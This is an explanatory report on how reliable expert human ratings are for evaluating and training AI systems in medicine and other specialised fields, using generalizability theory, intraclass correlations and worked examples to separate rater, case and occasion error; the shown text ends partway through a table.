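# How reliable is expert human feedback for overseeing AI in medicine, law and other specialised fields

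## What expert feedback is used for and what makes it reliable

Expert feedback consists of judgments by doctors, lawyers and other trained people about the output of AI systems. An expert may score or label an answer, choose between two answers, or write down what a good answer should contain. Developers and evaluators pay for these judgments when a layperson cannot tell a good answer from a merely plausible one. But experts often disagree about the same answer, and what a developer can infer from their scores depends on how much they disagree and why.

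*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) includes two AI answers to a question about which laboratory tests a patient needs each year after bariatric (weight-loss) surgery. One answer recommends blood tests every three months in the first year, every six months in the second and annually after that. It lists nutrients to test, including vitamin B12, iron, zinc, copper and thiamine, but omits vitamin A. The other answer includes vitamin A, especially for patients who have had a gastric bypass.

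Suppose three doctors score the first answer for completeness on a scale from 1 to 4, and give it 4, 3 and 2. (The answer is real, but the scores are invented.) A developer could simply record the average, 3, but the scores have several possible explanations. The answer may be fine and the third doctor strict with everybody, the first doctor may have skimmed it, or the three may have had different patients in mind. One answer is also little evidence of whether the AI system generally gives complete answers.

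A rater is a person or model that assigns a score or label, so each of the three doctors is a rater. A case is the question together with the AI answer. Rubric dimensions are the aspects on which raters score an answer, such as completeness, accuracy and safety. A rubric is the written guide that sets out these dimensions, or a list of specific criteria for an answer to meet.

### Four uses of expert ratings

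One use of expert feedback is as training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of AI answers, the developer trains a "reward model" to predict which answer people would prefer, and the AI system then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, note that safety classifiers, which sort acceptable from unsafe content, also learn from human labels. They cite work in which about 1,000 carefully chosen examples were enough to adapt a model to a specialised task. With a set that small, one expert's habits can shape the result. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI projects, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, who grade AI work such as draft legal briefs against detailed rubrics.

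Experts also write the rubrics. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), two clinicians independently wrote criteria for each patient encounter, covering accuracy, the appropriateness of clinical actions, workflow and safety. Before writing, each clinician compared three to five AI-generated notes on the encounter and picked the best and worst. The researchers accepted a rubric only if, when an automated scorer used it, the lowest score for the clinician's best note was higher than the highest score for the worst. This is a sensible check that the rubric captures its author's opinion, but it doesn't show whether a second clinician would agree.

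The third use is in benchmark scores, and this is the use the public sees. An evaluator averages ratings over many cases to measure how good a system is, or which of several is best. Physicians don't have to look at the system being scored. For example, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports a study in which an AI model, GPT-4.1, graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews on medical questions against criteria that physicians had written for HealthBench, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark of health conversations.

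The fourth use of expert feedback is to check AI judges, which are language models used to score the output of other models. GPT-4.1 was acting as an AI judge in the example above, and the researchers compared its grades with 6,200 existing physician grades before relying on it. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) describes a larger resource of this kind, which pools 9,217 scores from eleven physicians on 5,250 combinations of response and rubric, or fewer than two scores per combination. An AI judge that passes such a test may go on to grade far more answers than the eleven physicians read, and any peculiarity in their scoring can carry over into those grades.

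AI judges are part of scalable oversight, a wider effort to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot reliably or affordably judge unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites two earlier definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. A hospital with ten cardiologists and a million AI answers to check faces the first problem even if every cardiologist is better than the AI. Hiring more cardiologists would not solve the second problem.

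In an intermediate case, the knowledge exists but no one person has all of it. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes that specialists use "complementary labels" to mark a particular answer as wrong without identifying the right one. The method estimates a system's accuracy from many of these labels and a few ordinary ones. It still requires specialists to be right about the answers they rule out.

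### A public conclusion that rested on twelve clinicians

In a comparison published in *Nature Medicine* on June 12, 2026, Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and colleagues tested two specialist medical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, against three general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The general models outperformed the specialist tools on 500 licensing-exam questions and on 500 items from HealthBench. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports peer reviewers' concern that the general models had probably been trained on the benchmark answers.

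The researchers then added 100 questions based on real physicians' queries. Three doctors from a pool of twelve rated each answer for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety, without knowing which system had produced it. The general models came out ahead again. According to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, the systems fell into two tiers, with the specialist tools in the lower one, roughly level with Google's AI Overview. With six systems in the comparison, the twelve doctors completed 1,800 ratings, about 150 each, if every answer received all three.

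Axios (2026) presented the conclusion as a threat to the commercial position of OpenEvidence, which investors had valued at $12 billion earlier in the year. UpToDate objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard. OpenEvidence called for a retraction and alleged an undisclosed conflict of interest, but Oermann stood by the results and the disclosures. Spichak interviewed two outside researchers, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT and the physician Adam Rodman. Both found the most compelling part of the paper to be the comparison on real queries, which was also the part that depended entirely on the twelve clinicians' judgment.

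By the end of July, another study had found the opposite. Feng and colleagues had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to questions in their own specialties, again blind. OpenEvidence beat GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on all five dimensions. OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, but the researchers who analysed the data were not affiliated with the company. But another blinded expert rating, *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care*, ranked the general-purpose ChatGPT-5 Thinking above both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device.

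### Raters who agree and are wrong

Reliability is the extent to which repeating a measurement with other raters, cases or occasions would give the same result. Validity is the extent to which a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are perfectly reliable but wrong. A thermometer whose readings jump about at random is worse, because nobody can learn the temperature from a single reading.

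Like the first thermometer, a panel of experts can be consistent but wrong. If all three doctors in the bariatric example had trained at a hospital where nobody tests for vitamin A, they might all give the answer a 4. If patients do need the test, all three would be wrong despite agreeing completely. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) explains that raters may misread the concept in the same way, share a mistaken assumption, or fill a gap in the instructions with the same guess. Adding a fourth rater with the same background would make the panel look more trustworthy without correcting the error.

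Efforts to raise agreement between labellers can damage validity. One researcher whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotyping. The team could not agree on how to label single sentences because people in court constantly interrupt one another. They switched to longer passages, expecting better agreement, but a passage with five sexual remarks about a woman then counted the same as a passage with one. The new labels were more reliable but worse for measuring how often jurors heard such remarks.

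A similar worry applies to the medical comparisons. Ghassemi suggested that clinicians would naturally favour general models because those models write fluently. Feng and colleagues found that every system, including the weakest, won more accuracy comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. Longer answers may contain more correct information, but if the doctors were partly rewarding length, recruiting more of them would make the results more precise without removing that preference.

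An expert's ratings can also change from one occasion to the next. A doctor who gives an answer a 3 on Monday may give the same answer a 2 on Friday. Researchers rarely check for this. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers, of which 56 reported whether raters agreed with their own earlier labels.

### Three causes of disagreement

The doctor who gave the bariatric answer a 2 may have read too fast and missed the line on zinc and copper. That would be a slip, meaning a score that is wrong by the doctor's own standards and that the doctor would correct on a second look.

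The doctors may instead have disagreed because they lacked information. The question does not specify which operation the patient had, and a gastric bypass calls for closer monitoring than an operation that leaves absorption largely intact. A doctor who pictures a bypass patient might mark the answer down for omitting vitamin A, while one who pictures a different patient might see nothing missing. Instructions can have similar gaps, for instance if raters aren't told whether "complete" means complete for this patient or for any patient.

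Finally, the doctors may have read everything and pictured the same patient but still disagree because they hold different standards. One might want a routine panel to catch every possible deficiency, while another thinks needless tests waste money and raise false alarms. Jafari and colleagues found differences of this kind when they interviewed psychiatrists who had rated AI responses on mental health.

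Other authors divide the causes of disagreement into more than three. Harvey and colleagues separate gaps in the instructions from gaps in the data, and add a fifth cause, the wrong sort of rater for the job, such as an AI model labelling what should be human preferences. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) summarises a 2023 scheme that distinguishes sloppy work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Three causes are enough to show why the distinction matters, because each calls for a different remedy. Training, feedback and extra raters reduce the effect of slips. Missing information calls for a better question or clearer instructions. Where standards differ, someone has to decide which standard the AI system should meet, or whether it should allow for more than one. Harvey and colleagues describe managers who treated all low agreement as carelessness and refused to pay large numbers of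 workers when the task was probably unclear.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) gives partial evidence of how much each cause contributes to disagreement. It analyses 60,896 physician judgments of whether an AI answer met a criterion. Physicians split on 22.5% of cases. The rate was 28.0% when a separate group of physicians had marked the conversation as lacking context or ambiguously phrased, and 13.2% when that group saw no uncertainty. It was barely higher, at 13.4%, for conversations in which medicine itself has no settled answer.

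This is encouraging because evaluators can supply missing facts more easily than they can settle medical controversies. But the uncertainty labels account for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The data also don't show how much of the disagreement comes from grading slips, because no physician graded the same case twice. And 94% of the cases had exactly two graders, so when they disagreed, there was no majority to suggest which of them had slipped.

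### One answer or a whole system

The discussion of the scores of 4, 3 and 2 has so far concerned a single answer, but a developer may want to know whether the system usually gives complete answers. These questions have different objects of measurement, the term for what the scores are meant to tell apart. The object may be single answers or whole AI systems, and the same ratings can be poor evidence about a single answer but good evidence about a system.

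In the survey by Feng and colleagues, two physicians who saw the same pair of answers gave ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale about three times in four. That is a lenient test. After correction for the agreement expected by chance, the figures were between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on how easy an answer is to verify, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers call most of these values moderate to high, which seems generous. A single physician's preference between two answers is weak evidence of what another physician would prefer.

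Yet over hundreds of comparisons, OpenEvidence's win rate on accuracy exceeded its loss rate by 24.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 30.8). Averaging explains the contrast. Rating errors sometimes favour one system and sometimes its rival, so they mostly cancel out. A doctor who is strict with every answer lowers all systems' ratings equally, provided strict doctors are spread evenly across the systems. Even so, a clear overall lead is a weak guide to whether a system's next answer will be the better one. Physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 in only 38.1% of their direct comparisons, and the rest were ties or losses.

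Average scores also depend on which cases are sampled. A system that is strong in cardiology will look better on a set full of cardiology questions. This may not change the order of systems whose scores are far apart, but systems with similar scores can swap places when the questions or raters change. In the same survey, physicians preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro to Claude Opus 4.8 on accuracy 28.5% of the time and Claude to Gemini 26.4% of the time, a gap too small to base a purchase on. Splitting the variation in scores into the parts due to raters, cases and their combinations shows which of these limits the reliability of a given conclusion.

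Of the four uses, benchmark scoring needs only a dependable average. Training AI, checking AI judges and assessing whether a particular reply to a patient was dangerous depend much more on the labels for single answers. A panel large enough to produce a ranking may therefore be far too small to supply labels for these other uses.

Averaging ratings also cannot correct for design choices that affect every rating in a study. The questions in the *Nature Medicine* comparison came from a hospital's ChatGPT service, and those in the later survey came from OpenEvidence's own platform. The twelve clinicians worked at one institution, scored answers one at a time and were not known to be matched to questions by specialty. The 149 physicians worked in 36 states, compared pairs of answers within their specialty, and were the 1.2% who completed the survey among the 12,000 OpenEvidence had emailed. Some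 of the models in the later survey were newer versions. Any of these differences might have reversed the result, and Feng and colleagues say that they cannot tell which did. They computed their confidence interval by resampling the questions, so it accounts for a different draw from the same pool but not for a different pool, kind of rater or way of asking.

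## Separating the sources of variation in expert ratings

When three doctors give an answer a 4, a 3 and a 2, the average doesn't show why their scores differ. Classical test theory, the older approach to reliability, is little help because it treats each score as a true value plus a single error term. Generalizability theory separates that error by source. Cappelleri's *Generalizability Theory for Clinician-Rated Outcomes* credits the theory to Lee Cronbach and colleagues, who set it out in 1972. Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) underlies much of the later teaching material, including *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a course from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME).

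The theory grew up in education, where a student's mark depends on the student but also on which questions came up, who marked them and how everyone was performing that day. *Clinical assessment of transthoracic echocardiography skills*, a study of skill at heart ultrasound, explains that more familiar statistics each account for only one source of error, although in practice several affect a score at once. An intraclass correlation or a kappa, both measures of agreement between raters, accounts only for rater effects. Cronbach's alpha accounts only for differences between test items, and a test-retest correlation only for differences between occasions.

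Sources of variation in a measurement procedure, such as raters, cases and occasions, are called facets. No rule determines which facets a study should include, and Tavakol and Brennan (2013), in *Medical education assessment*, leave it to the investigator to justify the choice. The aim is to use the observed scores to estimate the "universe score", the average a system would receive over all the raters and cases the investigator would have accepted as substitutes for those used.

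### Seven parts of a score

Suppose several AI systems answer the same medical questions, and every doctor on a panel scores every answer once. All the systems get the same questions, so a case here is just the question. The score X that rater r gives to system s on case c is then

X = μ + s + c + r + sc + sr + cr + scr,e

where μ is the average of all the scores and every other term is a number of points above or below it. The terms with two letters are interactions, which are departures that appear only for a particular combination. If the effects are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the scores, which gives seven variance components. Stanford AIMS Lab writes out the same seven for AI models, test items and raters.

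| Component | Meaning when experts grade AI systems |
|---|---|
| Systems, σ²(s) | Some systems are better than others on average |
| Cases, σ²(c) | Some questions are harder, so every system scores lower on them |
| Raters, σ²(r) | Some doctors score higher than others across the board (leniency) |
| System by case, σ²(sc) | A system does well on some questions and badly on others |
| System by rater, σ²(sr) | A doctor favours one system throughout, perhaps for its style |
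| Case by rater, σ²(cr) | A doctor is unusually strict about certain questions, whichever system answers |
| Residual, σ²(scr,e) | A doctor's reaction to one system's answer to one question, plus slips, mood and anything else the study did not record |

The number of components grows quickly with the number of sources. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) crosses five sources, including patients, AI models and prompt templates, which gives 31 components to estimate. A G study estimates the components, and a D study uses them to predict how reliable a different design would be, such as one with more raters.

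Which components count as error depends on the conclusion the developer wants to draw. A developer who wants to rank systems needs high relative reliability, which means that σ²(s) is large compared with the components that can change the order, namely σ²(sc), σ²(sr) and the residual. A hard question or a strict doctor lowers every system's score equally, so these effects don't affect the ranking. A developer who wants to know whether a system reaches a fixed standard, such as an average of 4 out of 5, needs high absolute reliability. This counts all six other components as error, so it can never be higher than relative reliability.

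What counts as error changes again when the object of measurement is a single answer. If a hard question leads to a worse answer, that is a real difference in quality between answers, so σ²(c) and σ²(sc) are no longer error. Only the components that involve raters still count as error.

*Validity, reliability and feasibility of a new observation rating tool* gives realistic sizes for all seven components, from two forms on which raters scored medical students' clinical reasoning. Students take the place of AI systems here, and the lines on the form take the place of cases. Real differences between students made up only 16% of the variance on one form and 12% on the other. Rater leniency made up 8% and 4%, the student-by-rater interaction 24% and 23%, and the residual 33% and 40%. Correcting each rater's scores for leniency would have removed little of the error, because the raters differed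 much more about particular students than in their general strictness.

### Crossed and nested designs

In a crossed design, every rater scores everything. Raters are nested within cases if each case has its own raters. Much expert grading of AI is at least partly nested, because doctors' time is expensive and evaluators prefer to send cardiology questions to cardiologists. In the *Nature Medicine* comparison, for example, three of the twelve doctors rated each answer.

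When doctors are nested within questions, a study cannot estimate some variance components separately. If a doctor grades only one question and gives low scores, nobody can tell whether that doctor is strict in general or strict about that question. The study can therefore estimate only the sum of σ²(r) and σ²(cr), and it likewise cannot separate σ²(sr) from the residual. This is tolerable when comparing systems, provided the same doctors grade every system's answer to a given question.

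When different doctors grade different systems, differences in leniency go straight into the systems' scores, and a system can win because its graders were lenient. NCME's formulas reflect this problem, since relative error becomes as large as absolute error when each object of measurement has its own separate set of conditions. NCME generally prefers a fully crossed G study. An investigator can use crossed estimates to work out what a nested design would have given, but can't recover crossed estimates from a nested design, because it merges components that can't then be separated.

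### Random and fixed facets

A facet, such as raters or cases, is random if the ones in the study stand for others that the investigator would have been equally happy to use. It is fixed if the conclusion concerns only the ones in the study. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), which compares human and AI essay graders, treats raters and writing tasks as random. It treats the type of task as fixed, because every version of the exam contains the same two types.

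The same ratings can yield different reliability figures depending on whether the tasks are treated as a sample of a wider set or as the only ones of interest. In an example from NCME, two raters score students on three writing prompts. Relative reliability is 0.74 if the prompts stand for all prompts of their kind, and 0.88 if only those three matter. The figures differ because some students happen to be good at those three prompts, which counts as error when measuring writing in general but as a real difference between students when measuring performance on those prompts alone.

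An evaluator could make a medical benchmark look more dependable in the same way, by treating its 100 questions as though they covered all of medicine, but few people who read a leaderboard want to know only about those questions. Treating an AI judge as fixed is more reasonable if the developer will always use the same model with the same prompt, though the result then applies only to that judge.

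### A worked example

Suppose three raters each score the same three answers from 1 to 5. The scores are invented.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4.00 |
| Answer B | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.33 |
| Answer C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.67 |
| Mean | 4.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

The only two sources of variation here are answers and raters, which gives three components instead of seven. Analysis of variance gives the following estimates (author's calculation, treating raters as random).

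The answers' means lie 1.00, 0.33 and 1.33 points from the overall mean of 3. Squaring these distances, adding the squares and multiplying by the number of raters gives 8.67. Dividing this by 2, one less than the number of answers, gives a "mean square" of 4.33. The same steps for the raters, whose means lie 1, 0 and 1 points from the overall mean, give 6.00 and a mean square of 3.00.

The residual is the variation that the rater and answer means don't explain. Rater 2 is exactly average in leniency, so their expected score for answer B is its mean of 3.33. They actually gave it 4, which leaves 0.67 unexplained. The squares of all nine remainders add up to 1.33, and dividing by 4 (two times two) gives a mean square of 0.33.

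Mean squares overstate the real differences, because random error also spreads the means apart. The formulas in NCME's course correct for this by subtracting the residual and dividing by the number of scores in each mean:

- Answers: (4.33 − 0.33) / 3 = 1.33
- Raters: (3.00 − 0.33) / 3 = 0.89
- Residual: 0.33

For a single rater, relative reliability is 1.33 / (1.33 + 0.33) = 0.80. Absolute reliability also counts leniency as error, so it is 1.33 / (1.33 + 0.89 + 0.33) = 0.52.

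The gap matters when answers must meet a fixed cutoff. Raters 1 and 3 both rank the answers A, B, C, and rater 2 differs only by tying A with B, so anyone who wants the best of the three answers could rely on any of these raters. But a clinic that sends patients only answers scoring 3 or more would send all three using rater 1's scores, A and B using rater 2's, and only A using rater 3's.

Nine scores are far too few for a real G study. Estimates from small samples vary widely from one sample to the next, and an estimated variance component can be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. Investigators usually set negative estimates to zero.

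### The intraclass correlation

Both of these reliabilities are intraclass correlations (ICCs). *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes an ICC as the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. The consistency form leaves leniency out of the unwanted variance and gives 0.80 in the example, while the absolute-agreement form includes it and gives 0.52. *Generalizability theory for the perplexed* (Bloch and Norman, 2012) expresses the same ratio in terms of signal and noise. The signal here (1.33) is four times the noise (0.33), so the consistency ICC is 4 / (1 + 4), or 0.80.

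Published studies use confusing labels for these statistics. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* lists ten forms of the ICC that McGraw and Wong defined in 1996, along with the older names from Shrout and Fleiss (1979). Under the older names, ICC(2,1) is absolute agreement for one rater and ICC(3,1) is consistency for one rater. Five of the ten forms describe the average of several raters, which is usually more reliable than one rater's score. A reader who sees only "ICC = 0.80" therefore cannot tell whether the raters agreed on the level of the scores or how reliable a single expert's label is.

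Liljequist and colleagues recommend calculating both forms. The two nearly match when the raters were about equally lenient, and consistency is clearly higher when some were more lenient than others. An F-test can test whether the difference between raters is more than chance. In the example, F is 3.00 / 0.33 = 9, with a p-value of about 0.03 (author's calculation). The oldest ICC formula makes no allowance for systematic differences between raters and gives 0.46 for the same nine scores. Liljequist and colleagues call it invalid and misleading when such differences exist.

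### What a single rating cannot show

Rater 2 gave answer B two-thirds of a point more than expected. Perhaps rater 2 sees merit in B that the others miss and would give it a 4 every time, or perhaps rater 2 was in a hurry and would give it a 3 tomorrow. With only one score per rater and answer, we can't distinguish a stable interaction between rater and answer from random error. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* leaves the interaction out of its model for this reason.

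The only direct way to measure inconsistency over time is to have the same expert score the same answer again, preferably after long enough to have forgotten the first score. Adding a fourth rater would not separate this inconsistency from stable disagreement between raters, because the new rater's scores could also differ for either reason. Suppose the three raters rescored the answers, and the variance between each rater's own repeated scores was 0.25. Stable disagreement would then account for about 0.08 of the residual of 0.33, so a meeting to agree on standards would address the smaller part of the problem.

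A made-up example from Cappelleri shows how much collecting ratings only once can overstate reliability. Three physiotherapists score the physical function of five patients in week one and again in week two. Using both weeks of data, the relative reliability of a score from one rater on one occasion is only 0.28. The same analysis gives 0.84 for week one alone and 0.66 for week two alone (author's calculation from Cappelleri's data). The physiotherapists largely agree within each week, but the patients' order changes from one week to the next. This patient-by-occasion interaction makes up 47.5% of the total variance. Anyone analysing a single week would have mistaken it for lasting differences between patients.

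Brennan calls this "the problem of one": if a study has only one condition of a facet, that facet's effects are mixed into other variance components. Evaluators of AI have an advantage over physiotherapists, because a saved answer, unlike a patient, doesn't get better or worse in a week. If an expert's score for it changes, the change came from the expert. That advantage disappears if the system writes a new answer for each occasion, since the same model can respond differently to the same prompt.

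### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Readers may know these ideas by the names used in *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021). Sibony and Sunstein's summary of the book uses the example of two judges who sentence the same ten defendants. One judge may be tougher on average, which is level noise. The judges may also rank the ten cases differently, which is pattern noise. For instance, the judge who is usually more lenient may be the harsher one when the offender has reoffended or the victim was especially vulnerable. Either judge might also sentence differently on a bad day, which is occasion noise. In a study Sibony and Sunstein cite, the average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

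These terms correspond closely to the variance components. The book measures noise as a standard deviation, so the quantities add up only after squaring. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for radiation oncologists, gives the book's equation for total noise, called system noise: system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *"Noise" and Social Judgment Theory*, divide pattern noise further: pattern noise² = stable pattern noise² + occasion noise². In the worked example, level noise is √0.89, or 0.94 points, pattern noise is √0.33, or 0.58 points, and system noise is 1.11 points. Dividing the pattern noise in this example would require repeat ratings. Medicine has long had its own terms for much the same thing, and *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* divides noise into inter-rater and intra-rater reliability.

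According to a passage from the book quoted by Econlib, noise comes mostly from interactions and much less from differences in level. The ratings of medical students fit that claim well, since the student-by-rater component was three to six times the size of the rater component. In the worked example, however, leniency is the larger part, so the pattern can't be assumed without measuring it.

Doherty and colleagues object to calling stable patterns "noise". They prefer "judgment policy", which they say reflects a judge's goals, values, training and experience, and often the grounds for an honest difference of opinion. This seems right for some expert grading. A G study can measure how much two doctors' standards for routine blood tests differ, but it cannot show that either doctor is wrong.

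A regression can also be used to estimate inconsistency without repeat ratings. It predicts a judge's scores from features of the cases, and whatever it fails to predict is treated as inconsistency. In one study, 16 insurance managers judged job applicants from case files. The correlation between each manager's judgments and the predictions from that manager's own regression ranged from 0.45 to 0.70. But a manager may respond consistently to something the regression leaves out, so the unexplained part is better read as a rough upper limit on inconsistency than as a measurement of it.

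Researchers also need to be careful when they apply these terms to AI data. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) first define pattern noise as the spread of the prompts' average labels. They notice that this spread is 0.49 even if everybody agrees that 60 sentences out of 100 are plausible and 40 are not, and they propose a modified version. In terms of variance components, the original formula measures differences between cases, which are not noise. The study also cannot isolate occasion noise, because each annotator labelled a prompt at most once.

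### Rater severity in L2-Bench

The rater component is unusually large in the ratings collected for *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI systems help people teach and learn English as a second language. To check the benchmark itself, Edgell and colleagues asked 221 education practitioners in 45 countries to rate the authenticity of its tasks and the adequacy of its scoring criteria on five-point scales. The practitioners gave 1,447 ratings of 474 tasks. Stable differences in severity between practitioners accounted for 27% of the variance in the authenticity ratings (a variance of 0.158, against 0.436 for the remainder) and 33% in the criteria ratings (0.163 against 0.340).

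The standard deviation of severity is therefore about 0.4 points on both scales. Tasks averaged 4.42 for authenticity, against a target of 4.0, so a practitioner moderately stricter than average would have rated a typical task at the target. Differences in severity hardly affect the overall average, because the sample included 221 people, but they matter far more for the verdict on any one task, which was based on about three ratings.

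Edgell and colleagues' statistical model has a term for raters but none for tasks, so the remaining 67 to 73% of the variance combines real differences between tasks with pattern noise and slips. It therefore can't support their conclusion that practitioners track a shared signal of quality. Raters who scored tasks of identical quality at random around their own averages could have produced the same percentages. Edgell and colleagues also use "ICC" for the raters' share of the variance, the reverse of the usual meaning, so a high value in their results means less agreement between raters.

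Some of the apparent severity may also come from the tasks. The researchers assigned practitioners to areas that matched their experience, and a practitioner who happened to receive weaker tasks would look strict.

Severity is in principle the easiest component to remove, since an evaluator can estimate how strict each person is and adjust the scores. In the L2-Bench data, however, each practitioner gave only about 6.5 ratings on average, so an estimate of one person's severity would have a standard error of roughly 0.26 points, well over half the 0.4-point spread it is meant to correct (author's calculation, ignoring differences between tasks). Practitioners differed in severity even though Edgell and colleagues had supplied calibration slides and a 20-minute recording, and required every practitioner to confirm at each login that they had viewed them.

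## How many experts and how many cases

Evaluators usually average many scores, which reduces some errors much faster than others. Once a G study has estimated the variance components, a D study can predict how much error would remain with any number of cases and raters, including untested combinations.

### The formulas

Suppose n_r raters all score every system's answers to the same n_c cases. For ranking systems, the error variance of a system's average score is

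relative error = σ²(sc)/n_c + σ²(sr)/n_r + σ²(scr,e)/(n_c × n_r)

For comparing a system with a fixed standard, it is

absolute error = relative error + σ²(c)/n_c + σ²(r)/n_r + σ²(cr)/(n_c × n_r)

In both cases, reliability is σ²(s) divided by the sum of σ²(s) and the error.

Adding cases shrinks the variance terms for case difficulty, σ²(c), and the interaction between system and case, σ²(sc). Adding raters shrinks the terms for rater leniency, σ²(r), and the interaction between system and rater, σ²(sr). The other two components shrink as the total number of ratings grows, however the evaluator divides them between cases and raters. Extra raters therefore can't make up for having too few cases, nor can extra cases correct for a single rater's preference for one system's style.

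### When cases matter more

*Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory* (Brennan, 2000) analyses a Californian science assessment from 1989–90. Students did five practical tasks, such as testing lake water to find out why fish were dying, and three raters scored every task from 0 to 4. Students correspond to AI systems, and tasks to cases. The variance component was 0.298 for students, 0.493 for the student-by-task interaction and 0.148 for the residual. Tasks differed a little in difficulty (0.092), and the remaining components, all involving raters, were 0.003 or less.

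With five tasks and three raters, relative reliability is

0.298 / (0.298 + 0.493/5 + 0.148/15) = 0.73

With ten tasks and one rater, it is

0.298 / (0.298 + 0.493/10 + 0.148/10) = 0.82

The design with one rater is more reliable even though it uses ten ratings per student instead of fifteen. With only five tasks, reliability could not exceed 0.75 however many raters were added (author's calculation). Students' results depended heavily on which tasks they got, and more raters would only have measured the same five performances more precisely.

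With the same components, fifteen ratings per student give a reliability of 0.87 if they cover fifteen tasks once each, 0.73 if they cover five tasks three times each, and 0.37 if all fifteen go to one task (author's calculations). The residual adds the same error, 0.148/15, in all three designs, so the whole difference comes from the number of tasks.

Brennan reports that performance assessments typically have a large person-by-task component, and attributes their small rater components to well-defined rubrics and good training. Köroğlu (2025), in *Assessing the Reliability of Open-Ended Exams*, found a similar pattern when two raters marked 76 university students on five written questions. The student-by-question interaction accounted for 30.7% of the variance and rater leniency for 1.5%. Köroğlu recommends at least eight questions and at least three raters, but these results give little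 reason for the extra raters. With eight questions, going from one rater to three would triple the marking and raise relative reliability only from 0.937 to 0.940 (author's calculation).

### When raters matter more

Expert ratings of AI may not look like this. In the ratings of medical students' clinical reasoning described earlier, real differences between students made up 16% of the variance on one form, and the student-by-rater interaction made up 24%. One rater's reliability therefore could not exceed 16 / (16 + 24) = 0.40, however many lines the form had. Reaching 0.80 would take six raters even with unlimited lines, and more on a form of realistic length (author's calculations).

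In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) measured the same kind of ceiling for AI judges. Nine judges scored 42 systems from 0 to 5 on questions from several benchmarks, including MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. On MT-Bench, a single judge's reliability levelled off at 0.60 as the number of questions grew. Reaching 0.80 with 30 questions required 25 judges.

Those figures depend on which judges count as acceptable substitutes for one another. Anand had included a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. With only the six current models, the ceiling rose to 0.798 and five judges were enough. The task format mattered even more. When judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, the estimated ceiling was 0.986 and one judge was enough. However, a system won these comparisons 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer appeared first, so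 evaluators who use this format need to show each pair in both orders.

A human panel can also avoid the ceiling by rotating its members. If each case has its own raters, a rater's bias toward one system affects only that rater's cases, so the formula divides σ²(sr) by n_c × n_r instead of by n_r alone. In the writing example from NCME, giving each prompt its own pair of raters raises relative reliability only from 0.74 to 0.76 with the same number of ratings, because the person-by-rater component is small. Rotation may help much more when an evaluator has forty doctors for an hour each, as long as each doctor grades every system's answer to a given question.

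### Raters needed for a single answer

Adding cases doesn't help when the goal is to score a single answer, because scores for other answers contain almost no information about that one. The only way to reduce error is to collect more ratings of the same answer, and the Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much they will improve reliability.

Let S be the variance of the answers' true scores and N the error variance of one rating. The reliability of one rater, which is the single-rater ICC, is ρ = S / (S + N). Averaging k raters leaves S unchanged and divides N by k, so the reliability of the average is

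ρ_k = S / (S + N/k) = kS / (kS + N)

Dividing the top and bottom by S + N turns S into ρ and N into 1 − ρ, which gives

ρ_k = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Solving for k gives the number of raters needed to reach a target T:

k = T(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − T))

For a target of 0.80, this simplifies to 4(1 − ρ)/ρ. The table gives the results for three single-rater ICCs, rounded up to whole raters (author's calculations). The ICCs come from psychiatrists' ratings of AI responses on mental health and from a study of kidney disease (0.647), both described in later sections.

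| Single-rater ICC | Reliability of three raters' average | Raters for 0.70 | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.087 | 0.22 | 25 | 42 | 95 |
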